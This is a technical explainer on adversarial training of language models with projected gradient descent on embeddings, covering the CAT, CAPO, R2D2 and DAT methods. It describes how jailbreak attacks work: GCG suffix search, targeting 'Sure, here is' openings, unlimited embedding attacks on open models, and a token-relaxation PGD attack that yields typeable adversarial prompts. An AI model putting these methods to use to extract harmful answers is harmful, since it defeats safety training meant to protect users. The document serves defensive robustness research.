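# Adversarial training of language models with projected gradient descent on embeddings: method, robustness and costs

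## Background: adversarial training and why it moved from text to embeddings

Embedding-space adversarial training makes a language model harder to trick into harmful answers. During training, an automated attack shifts the embeddings of a harmful request, the vectors that represent it inside the model, to make a harmful answer more likely. The model is then updated to answer safely despite the shift. The attack takes a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard procedure for optimising a quantity within a fixed limit. Researchers use this method mainly because searching for actual text with the same effect takes far more computation. They began applying it to chat models in 2024, drawing on earlier work with image classifiers and on an older use of embedding perturbations that had little to do with security.

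### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The word "studying" might become the tokens "study" and "ing". The model has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, and for any sequence of tokens it computes the probability that each of the V comes next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this probability as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

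Tokens are entries in a list, but a neural network computes with real numbers. Before its first layer, the model therefore looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of real numbers. The rest of the model does arithmetic on vectors using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This arithmetic works equally well on vectors that don't correspond to any token. Nobody can type such a vector into a chat window, but anyone who trains the model or runs it on their own machine can input one directly.

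Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. For language models, this is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on changes. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, many thousands of times. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, which shows how to change them to raise or lower the loss.

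Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, often using human judgements about which of two answers is better. It works well enough that public chatbots refuse most plainly harmful requests. Zou and colleagues call it a "repair" to a model that can already produce the harmful content.

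A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model give a harmful answer it would otherwise have refused to give. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains such an answer. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that removes the model's safety behaviour, whether or not anyone intended that result.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training comes from computer vision, where researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. The remedy was to train on images altered in just this way, and to renew the alterations as the model changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that nearly all later work has used:

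$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, y the correct output, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum over δ is a search for the permitted change that raises the current model's loss most, and 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over the training data D. The outer minimum over θ is the training, which changes the weights to lower that average. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of examples, updates the weights, and then attacks the updated model on the next batch.

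Mądry and colleagues carried out the inner search with PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps on δ and moves δ back inside S after each one. The search could get stuck at one perturbation while another in S raised the loss much more. To test this, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD rarely misses a much more damaging perturbation, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist. Their best classifier of handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

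If such training makes the loss low for every perturbation in S, no attack from S succeeds, but this guarantees nothing about attacks outside S. For images, the natural choice for S is the set of changes too small to see. Prompts have no comparable choice. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that no human inspects what goes into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by being inconspicuous and can add as much gibberish as the model's maximum input length allows.

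### Why text resists the inner search

If an attacker can append k tokens of their choice to a harmful request, and each position can hold any of V tokens, there are $V^k$ possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a round number for illustration, and the 20-token suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested against, there are roughly $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ candidates, far too many to try them all.

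The space of slightly altered images is infinite, but an attacker can still search it by taking small steps in the direction the gradient gives. Text doesn't allow such small steps because there are no tokens between one vocabulary entry and the next. The gradient may indicate that moving a token's embedding slightly in one direction would lower the loss, but the attacker has to replace the whole token. The new token's embedding may be far away in a different direction, so the attacker has to run the model to see how the swap changed the loss.

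Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, works within this limitation. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", because a model that starts this way tends to comply. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. It then picks a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each one, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an openly available chat model. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on some commercial systems of the time, even though the attackers had no access to their weights.

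This trial and error takes a lot of computation. The GCG attack that Jain and colleagues used as a reference ran for 500 steps and required 513,000 model evaluations across two models. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where even demanding adversarial training schemes use fewer than ten gradient steps per update. Running an attack of that size inside every training step looked infeasible.

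So they tried a substitute that took less compute, mixing harmful prompts that people had written by hand into ordinary fine-tuning data, with a refusal as the desired answer. After 500 further steps on an existing chat model, the success rate of plain harmful requests dropped from 95% to 89%. With a GCG suffix attached, it barely changed, going from 96% to 95%. A second version also trained the model away from the harmful answers supplied with the prompts. That model ended up repeating words such as "cannot" and "harm" whatever the instruction, an early sign of how easily a model can learn to refuse everything. The substitute's failure shows that the inner search is needed, since fixed prompts do not adapt as the model changes.

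Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) was the first method to successfully include text attacks in the training loop. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presented it alongside a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences. Because GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training instead of starting each attack from scratch. At each step it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. It periodically resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

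The update combines a loss that raises the probability of a fixed refusal, a loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and ordinary training on harmless conversations. The resulting model had an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more robust open models at the time. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents R2D2 as the example of adversarial training built around HarmBench. Even with the persistent pool, R2D2 spends most of its computation on finding adversarial text.

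### From classifiers to chat models

A way to avoid the discrete search had existed for years, in work with a different purpose. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial training to text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Words can't be changed by infinitesimal amounts, so they perturbed the word embeddings instead. Because the model could learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, they normalised the embeddings to a standard scale.

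On a standard set of film reviews, a variant of the method that also learns from unlabelled texts cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of the same size helped less than any adversarial version, since a random direction in a high-dimensional space hardly affects the loss. Miyato and colleagues wanted a classifier that did better on ordinary text. They stated that they were not proposing a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an adversary would presumably have no access to the embedding layer.

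Two papers from 2019 applied the approach to BERT and related models, which are pre-trained and label text rather than write it. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used several PGD steps per update and raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa model. These gains were modest but surprising, because in computer vision adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10 or 15%. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalised the model whenever a tiny shift in the embeddings changed its output, to stop it from overfitting small datasets. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, used FreeLB on a smaller model but dropped it on the larger one, where the repeated passes through the network took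 too much computation and a lighter technique gave the same benefit.

Withstanding small embedding perturbations does not guarantee that a model will withstand text attacks. Zhu and colleagues wrote that their adversary is strictly stronger than one who works with text, since it can produce embeddings that no text can. But they kept the perturbations small, which rules out some changes a text attacker can make. Swapping one token for another can move an embedding further than a small limit allows, and a suffix adds new positions to the prompt, which shifting the existing embeddings cannot reproduce.

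*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) extended embedding perturbations to generative chat models, using them as an attack. The attack shifts the embeddings of many tokens at once, with no limit on the size of the shift, until the model begins its response with an agreeable phrase. Against Llama2-7b-chat, it produced that opening for every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the network. The attack counted as successful if the model gave the opening, though in some cases the answer that followed broke down into repetition. The attack threatens only open models, because it requires full access to the model and a perturbation found on one model can't simply be transferred to another with a different embedding space. Neither restriction matters in training, where the trainer always has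 full access to the model, and an attack that takes about nine passes is short enough to run inside a training loop.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) kept the general structure of R2D2's training but replaced the GCG search with ten steps of an embedding attack. It introduced two methods, CAT and CAPO, which differ mainly in how they keep the model useful on ordinary requests. Other researchers were perturbing the model's hidden layers at about the same time.

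The aim of adversarial training had also changed. As Mazeika and colleagues explain, training against small perturbations makes a model's output smooth, so that similar inputs get similar answers, whereas training against jailbreaks rules out certain outputs. CAT and CAPO combine the small, bounded perturbations of the older work with the forbidden answers of the newer work. Xhonneux and colleagues built their experiments around the open question of whether training against vectors that no user could type would protect a model against text that users do type.

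### Two different threats

A jailbreak attacker changes the input by choosing δ in the formula above, but cannot change the weights θ. Harmful fine-tuning changes θ after training, and whoever then uses the model can ask for what they want in plain words. Jain and colleagues noted in passing that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune away its safety behaviour and doesn't need clever prompts.

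This form of adversarial training is designed to address the first threat, attacks through the input. The inner search covers changes to the input but not to the weights, so the training objective does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests after someone trains it further. It might still refuse if training against shifted embeddings makes the safe behaviour harder to remove. Testing this requires fine-tuning the protected model and then counting its harmful answers, because a low jailbreak success rate does not show how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

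## How the embedding attack is computed

Every update on harmful data in CAT or CAPO starts with an embedding attack on the current model. Harmless examples go into training without an attack.

### One pass through the loop

The attack uses a harmful request x and a harmful target answer ŷ, which are paired in the training data. If the request is for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, the target might begin "Sure, here is a script". The program looks up the embeddings of the request's n tokens, $E(v_1), \ldots, E(v_n)$, each a vector of k numbers. It then creates a perturbation δ, which has one vector $\delta_i$ of k numbers per token, and feeds the model $E(v_i)+\delta_i$ in place of $E(v_i)$.

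The simplest starting value is δ = 0, which leaves the request as written. This works when the attack is meant to produce one particular answer, because some small shift will nearly always make that answer more likely. It doesn't work when the attack is meant to change the model's output as much as possible, whatever the change. The size of the change is at its minimum at δ = 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack has to start from random noise instead.

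Next, the model reads the shifted request followed by the target answer. One forward pass gives the probability of each target token given everything before it, and the program adds up the logarithms:

$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)=\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(\hat y_j \mid E(x)+\delta,\ \hat y_{1:j-1})$$

The attack does not change the embeddings of the target answer. During the search, the program only measures how likely the model is to produce this fixed answer. The model generates no text, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

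A backward pass then gives the gradient of this sum with respect to δ, which shows how changing each of the n × k numbers would affect the target's log-probability. The program moves δ a short way in a direction that raises that log-probability. If this takes any token's shift beyond the perturbation radius ε, the program shortens that shift to length ε, which is the "projected" part of projected gradient descent. The loop then repeats from the new δ.

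```
Input: harmful request x with n tokens, target answer ŷ,
       model with weights θ, radius ε, step size α, number of steps T

freeze θ                              (all weights, including the embedding table)
e ← E(x)                              (n embeddings)
δ ← 0                                 (n shifts, same shape as e)
repeat T times:
    s ← log p(ŷ | e + δ)              (forward pass)
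    g ← gradient of s with respect to δ   (backward pass)
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    for each token i from 1 to n:
        if length(δ_i) > ε:
            δ_i ← ε · δ_i / length(δ_i)
return δ
```

Nothing in the model changes while this loop runs. Once it ends, the trainer holds δ fixed and updates the model. Xhonneux and colleagues made these updates with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers of each model.

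Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, also applied LoRA to the embedding layer, so the embeddings can change from one update to the next. If they grow, an attack radius of fixed length allows a smaller change relative to their size. Miyato and colleagues had normalised their embeddings to prevent this.

### The allowed set

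Fu and Wang state the search problem compactly:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\,\ldots,\,\|\delta_n\|_2\,\le\,\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

$\|\delta_i\|_2$ is the L2 norm, or length, of a token's shift, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Limiting this length to ε keeps the shifted embedding within a ball of radius ε around the original. Each token has its own ball, so a large shift to one token doesn't reduce how far the others can move. In a request of 20 tokens with ε = 0.05, the whole perturbation can reach a length of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22.

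A ball of this kind is small compared with the distances between tokens, so the shifted vectors stay close to the words of the original request. For example, two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are √2 times that length apart. If ε is 5% of the length, the attack can move one embedding about 1/28 of the way to the other.

For some training batches, *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) centres the balls on a reworded version of the request instead of the original. The rewording changes the input a lot while keeping it real text, and the same loop of gradient steps then searches the embeddings near the new wording.

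### Why the step uses only signs

The update in the pseudocode is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{t})\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every number in δ moves by exactly α. Schwinn and colleagues, whose unlimited attack CAT adapts, chose this so that the size of a step would not depend on the size of the gradient. They found that raw gradients also work but take about ten times as many steps. Their printed formula mistakenly adds the gradient of a loss that the attack is supposed to lower. The formula above correctly adds the gradient of a log-probability that the attack is supposed to raise.

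Signed steps come from work on images, where the limit usually applies to each pixel separately. Under that limit, if the loss is approximately linear nearby, the best single step moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. Under a limit on L2 length, the best step follows the gradient itself. Using signs under an L2 limit is only modestly less effective. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, a signed step achieves about 80% of the gain of an equally long step along the gradient. Signed steps also move every token the same distance, so a comma moves as far as the word that makes a request harmful.

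### Two worked examples

Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, that ε = 0.05 and α = 0.04, and that the search starts at zero. Both entries of the gradient are positive, so the first step goes to (0.04, 0.04). The distance of this point from zero is √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.0566, which is more than ε. The projection keeps the direction and shortens the step by multiplying both numbers by 0.05/0.0566, or 0.884, which gives (0.035, 0.035), on the edge of the disc of radius ε.

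Suppose the gradient at this new point is positive in the first entry and negative in the second. The next step goes to (0.075, −0.005), and the projection brings it back to about (0.050, −0.003). The shift has the same length as before but a different direction. Once a shift reaches the edge, later steps mostly move it along the edge toward a direction with higher loss.

Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, use embeddings of 4,096 numbers. For both, the step size was 0.0001 and the radius 0.05. Each signed step changes all 4,096 numbers by 0.0001, so it moves a token by 0.0001 × √4096 = 0.0064, about an eighth of the radius.

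If all the steps point the same way, the shift grows as fast as possible, reaching a length of 0.0448 after seven steps and 0.0512 after eight, so the projection first acts at step 8. If the signs were independent and random at each step, the shift would have a length of only about 0.02 after all ten steps, and the projection would never act. An actual search falls between these cases, because the gradient changes as δ moves but stays correlated from one step to the next.

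### Aiming at an answer

The embedding attacks in CAT and CAPO are targeted, meaning that they raise the probability of one chosen wrong output, ŷ. The classical attack on an image classifier is untargeted, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong label that results.

The attack raises the probability of a harmful answer because lowering the probability of the usual refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", would not specifically lead to one. The model might instead refuse in other words, change the subject or produce nonsense, and none of these is a jailbreak. This problem doesn't arise with a classifier, which must choose a wrong label once it stops choosing the right one.

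Targeting also changes the min-max problem. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. Here the attacker raises the log-probability of ŷ, while the trainer lowers it and also raises the probability of a safe answer. The perturbation therefore maximizes only part of the training loss. Xhonneux and colleagues noted this and described two alternatives for later work. One attacks the safe answer directly. The other computes separate perturbations for the safe and harmful answers, which takes more computation.

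A weakness of targeted attacks is that they depend on the chosen text. The search finds a change to the embeddings that makes one answer more likely, but the model could comply with the same request in many other ways. Targeting an opening that agrees to the request, as GCG does, reduces this problem.

### Radius, step size and number of steps

The table below lists settings for CAT, CAPO and distributional adversarial training (DAT), which applies the CAT attack to a larger and more varied set of generated prompts. The CAT and CAPO settings come from Xhonneux and colleagues, and the DAT settings come from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the step size and the length of each model's embeddings, assuming signed steps, a perturbation that starts at zero and a radius that is an absolute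 length.

| Method and model | Limit on each token's shift | Step size α | Steps | Length of one signed step | Earliest step at which the projection acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, Gemma 2B | L2, 0.3 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.045 | 7 |
| CAT, Phi-3-mini | L2, 0.3 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.055 | 6 |
| CAT, Mistral-7B | L2, 0.05 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0064 | 8 |
| CAT, Llama 2 7B | L2, 0.05 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0064 | 8 |
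| CAT, Zephyr-7B | L2, 0.075 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0064 | never |
| CAPO, Gemma 2B | L2, 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.045 | 3 |
| CAPO, Phi-3-mini | L2, 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.055 | 1 |
| DAT, Llama 3 8B | 10,000,000 (no real limit) | 0.1 | 20 | 6.4 | never |
| DAT, Qwen2.5 14B | 10,000,000 (no real limit) | 0.1 | 40 | 7.2 | never |

The radii for CAT and CAPO are hard to interpret. Xhonneux and colleagues write that they set ε relative to the average length of each model's token embeddings, so a value of 0.05 could mean 5% of that average or an absolute length chosen with the average in mind. If it means 5%, a model whose embeddings have an average length of 2 would get an absolute radius of 0.1. The attack could not reach that radius, because ten steps of 0.0064 cover at most 0.064.

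The paper also gives inconsistent values for ε. Its main text gives 0.1 for both Gemma and Phi-3-mini, but its appendix lists 0.3 for both under CAT, and 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini under CAPO. The threefold difference for CAT matters because a larger ε tends to increase robustness but reduce answer quality. Anyone who wants to reproduce the CAT results for these two models would have to try both values. Fu and Wang used 0.05 for all six models they trained.

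The row for Zephyr-7B shows that the radius may not limit the attack. If the radius of 0.075 is an absolute length, ten steps can move a token by at most 0.064, so a larger radius would not change the attack. The limit would be the number of steps multiplied by their size.

Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity, which their code represents as the ten million in the table, and relied on the number of steps alone to limit the attack. This left them one fewer setting to tune. They did the same for the CAT model they trained for comparison, using 20 steps. The attack is still bounded, because 20 signed steps of size 0.1 can move a token's embedding in Llama 3 8B by at most 128. The step size therefore now largely limits the attack, as the radius did before.

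It is also a far stronger attack than the original, since a single step of 6.4 is more than a hundred times the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues set for Mistral-7B. The term "continuous adversarial training" therefore covers attacks that differ in strength by several orders of magnitude, and a result from one set of settings is weak evidence about another. Despite its large perturbations, DAT barely changed Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so perturbations evidently don't have to be small for a model to keep its knowledge.

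### Attacking with a single step

Each step of the attack adds a forward and a backward pass. Xhonneux and colleagues tried using only one step when training Gemma 2B with CAPO, setting the step size to ε and leaving the other settings unchanged. A signed step of this size goes far outside the ball. With ε = 0.1 and Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, it has length 4.5, and projecting it onto the ball leaves every number in the shift at plus or minus 0.0022. Every token therefore ends up on the edge of the ball, in the direction given by the signs of the initial gradient.

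The one-step model did at least as well against GCG as the ten-step model. The attack success rate fell from 70% without adversarial training to 7.5% after one-step training and 17.5% after ten-step training. These rates come from 40 harmful requests, so the gap between the two trained models is four requests and is no evidence that one step is better. One-step training reduced ordinary ability slightly more. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4, and scores on two sets of school science questions fell by 4.6 and 5.0 points instead of 2.6 and 4.4.

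One-step training is distrusted in image classification, where Mądry and colleagues saw classifiers learn to withstand the one-step attack but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. The GCG result is some reassurance, because GCG is a long search of a different kind and should have succeeded against a model that had merely adapted to the single step. But the experiment tested only one attack, GCG, on one model, Gemma 2B, so it supports no more than Xhonneux and colleagues claim for it, which is that it is a preliminary step towards training larger models.

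### What an unlimited attack reveals

Training can leave a model with gradients that are close to zero or point in useless directions. An attack that follows gradients then fails, and the model looks robust even though inputs that break it still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Adversarial training on embeddings carries this risk because it rewards the model when a gradient-based search fails.

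A standard test for obfuscated gradients is to remove the limit on the size of the shift. Some input that produces the harmful answer then almost certainly exists, so a working search should find it. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably at fault. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran this test, the loss on the harmful target fell to zero for every model, which means that each model was practically certain to give the target answer. They concluded that obfuscated gradients were not a problem for the attack.

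They also ran the attack within the radius used in training, and there the trained models resisted better than the untrained ones. If anything, the comparison favoured the untrained models, which faced a radius of 0.05, while the trained models faced their own training radii, all at least as large. The two results fit the aim of the training, which is to make models resist attacks within the training radius, with no guarantee beyond it.

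The test rules out a total failure of the gradients, but it doesn't show that ten steps find the worst shift inside a ball. A search with no distance limit can get past a flat or misleading region that would trap a search confined to the ball. Restarting the confined attack from many random points, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, would check this more directly.

People who run a trained model on their own machine can use the unlimited attack because they don't have to keep within a radius. Every model in the test remained as breakable by this attack as before, though perhaps after more steps. The result also helps explain why the number of steps matters so much in DAT. With no radius and enough steps, an attack would succeed every time, and the model could not learn to withstand it.

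### A different attack with the same name

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD to produce adversarial text that somebody could type. This attack cannot move embeddings to arbitrary points, so it applies PGD to the choice of tokens instead.

A one-hot vector represents one of the V tokens in a model's vocabulary as a list of V numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Geisler and colleagues relax this by allowing fractions, as long as no entry is negative and the entries add up to 1. A position in the prompt might then hold 0.6 of one token and 0.4 of another, and the model receives their embeddings blended in those proportions. The attack can adjust these blends with gradient steps because they vary smoothly.

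After a gradient step, the entries usually no longer add up to 1, so the projection replaces the list with the nearest valid one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a step might lead to (0.7, 0.6, −0.1). The projection subtracts 0.15 from each entry and replaces negative results with zero, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0) and removes the third token. Repeated projections remove most of the vocabulary in this way. On Falcon 7B Instruct, an open chat model, they narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten.

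A further projection limits how evenly the weight can spread over the remaining tokens, which pushes each position towards a single token. At every step, the program also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. The final prompt is the best text found, so it contains actual tokens rather than weighted blends.

After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 7B, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 83% for GCG. It reportedly needed up to ten times less computation than GCG for the same effect. The timings divide the computation among 25 prompts attacked in parallel, which suits large evaluations better than a single attack. Effective text was much harder to find than effective blends, and the search sometimes ran for many iterations before it improved on its best text.

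CAT and CAPO use PGD to move the embedding of each token in the request slightly in any direction, including directions that no combination of tokens would produce. Geisler and colleagues leave the request unchanged and use PGD to choose an entirely new suffix, with no limit on how far it lies from the starting text. Only their method produces text that an attacker can type into a chat window. Training doesn't require such text because the altered embeddings can be fed directly to the model.

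## How the model is trained against the attack

Once the attack has found a perturbation δ* for each harmful request in the batch, the update should change how the model answers the perturbed requests without changing its other answers. CAT and CAPO use the same attack but different losses for this update.

### The three terms of CAT

Each harmful training example consists of a request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. A separate set $D_u$ holds ordinary requests with good answers. CAT minimises

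$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim D}\Big[-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\alpha_a\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\Big]-\alpha_u\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)\sim D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The first term is the toward loss, which falls as the safe answer becomes more likely under attack. The second is the away loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third is the utility loss, the usual fine-tuning loss on unperturbed harmless data. Xhonneux and colleagues set the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_a$ to 0.5 and $\alpha_u$ to 1.

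R2D2 has the same three parts but uses a different away loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. The slope of this loss with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), so it pushes the model less as p falls. The slope is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The slope of CAT's away loss stays at 1 however small p becomes. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's away loss with embedding attacks and could not find a model that was both robust and still somewhat useful.

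Without the utility loss, the easiest way for the model to minimize the other two terms is to refuse everything, since neither term includes a request it should answer. Mazeika and colleagues had found the utility loss necessary for this reason.

Without the away loss, an attack that got the model to write "Sure, here is" might also get the rest of the harmful response. The toward loss only trains the model to produce the words of a refusal, and has no direct effect on what it writes after a harmful opening. The away loss also trains the model against the text that follows the opening, because it counts every token of ŷ.

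Without the toward loss, the model would learn which answer to avoid but not what to say instead. Nonsense or a different harmful answer would lower the away loss just as effectively as a refusal. These two failures are inferred from the form of the losses, not from experiments.

### Data and recipe

The harmful examples come from the adversarial training set that accompanies HarmBench. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that", so nobody has to write a separate refusal for each request. The harmless examples come from UltraChat200k, a large collection of ordinary chat conversations that R2D2 also used.

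Harmless examples outnumber harmful ones seven to one, so a batch of 64 holds eight harmful requests and 56 harmless conversations. The paper's appendix once gives the ratio as eight to one, but its listed share of 0.875 harmless data means seven to one. Most CAT models trained for five epochs (passes through the harmful data), while Llama 2 trained for two. The program cuts every example off at 256 tokens, so the utility loss covers only the opening of a long conversation.

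CAPO trains for 20 epochs on batches of 64 examples, all of them harmful. Its reported 360 updates therefore involve about 23,000 attacks, compared with about 6,200 in CAT's 780 updates. Both figures imply a harmful dataset of only 1,100 to 1,300 examples, which the model trains on repeatedly with new perturbations.

Xhonneux and colleagues saved memory during training by storing the models' original weights, which LoRA leaves fixed, at 4 bits each instead of the more usual 16. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

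Later work changed this recipe. Hu and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, batches of 8 or 16, and 16-bit weights. For Qwen2.5 14B, they also raised the toward weight to 0.7 and lowered the away weight to 0.3.

### Loss cut-offs

A constant slope makes the away loss effective, but the loss also has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the log-probability of the harmful answer long after the model has stopped giving it. In preliminary runs, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away loss dominated training, and models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems.

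Their solution was to choose a cut-off c for each of the two losses and almost switch the loss off once it falls below c. If L′ is the original loss, the version that fits this purpose is

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c\end{cases}$$

Below its cut-off, each loss has a thousandth of its usual slope. The cut-off is 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). If each loss is averaged over tokens, as in most training code, the toward loss has almost no effect once the refusal's tokens have a typical probability above $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The away loss has almost no effect once the harmful answer's tokens have a typical probability below $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%.

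The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, giving the full slope below c and a thousandth of it above. If the toward loss is 4, the refusal is still unlikely, but the printed formula turns the loss into 0.5035 with a slope of 0.001, so the model would hardly learn to refuse. If the loss did fall below 0.5, the full slope would return and push it down without limit, which is the over-optimisation the cut-off is meant to prevent.

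The inequality in the printed cut-off formula is almost certainly a misprint, though the paper alone doesn't show what the released code computes. The paper's appendix describes the cut-off as clamping values *below* a threshold, and the CAPO settings are consistent with that. They list a toward cut-off of 0 and an away cut-off of −∞. Neither loss can fall below its cut-off, so under the corrected formula these values disable the cut-offs. Under the printed formula, the cut-offs would apply at every step and make the away loss infinite.

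Two later groups changed the cut-offs in opposite directions. Fu and Wang loosened them, so that the losses switch off sooner, to preserve more of the model's usefulness. Their own variant, ER-CAT, also adds a penalty on the model's embedding table. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs and reported better robustness. Both choices make sense if the cut-offs trade some robustness for usefulness.

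### CAPO: a target instead of a push

CAPO gets its stopping point from the loss itself. It adapts preference optimisation, a family of methods that fine-tune a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. These methods start from a reward r(x, y) for each answer and look for the model that earns the most reward without moving far from the original model $p_{\theta_0}$. The penalty for moving is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The best model under this objective has a known form:

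$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. When one subtracts the reward of ŷ from that of y, the awkward term Z(x) drops out:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y)=\beta h,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

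The margin h measures how much more the model now favours y over ŷ than the original model did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, maximises log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If y is always the preferred answer, this objective keeps increasing as h grows, so DPO, like the away loss, has no floor.

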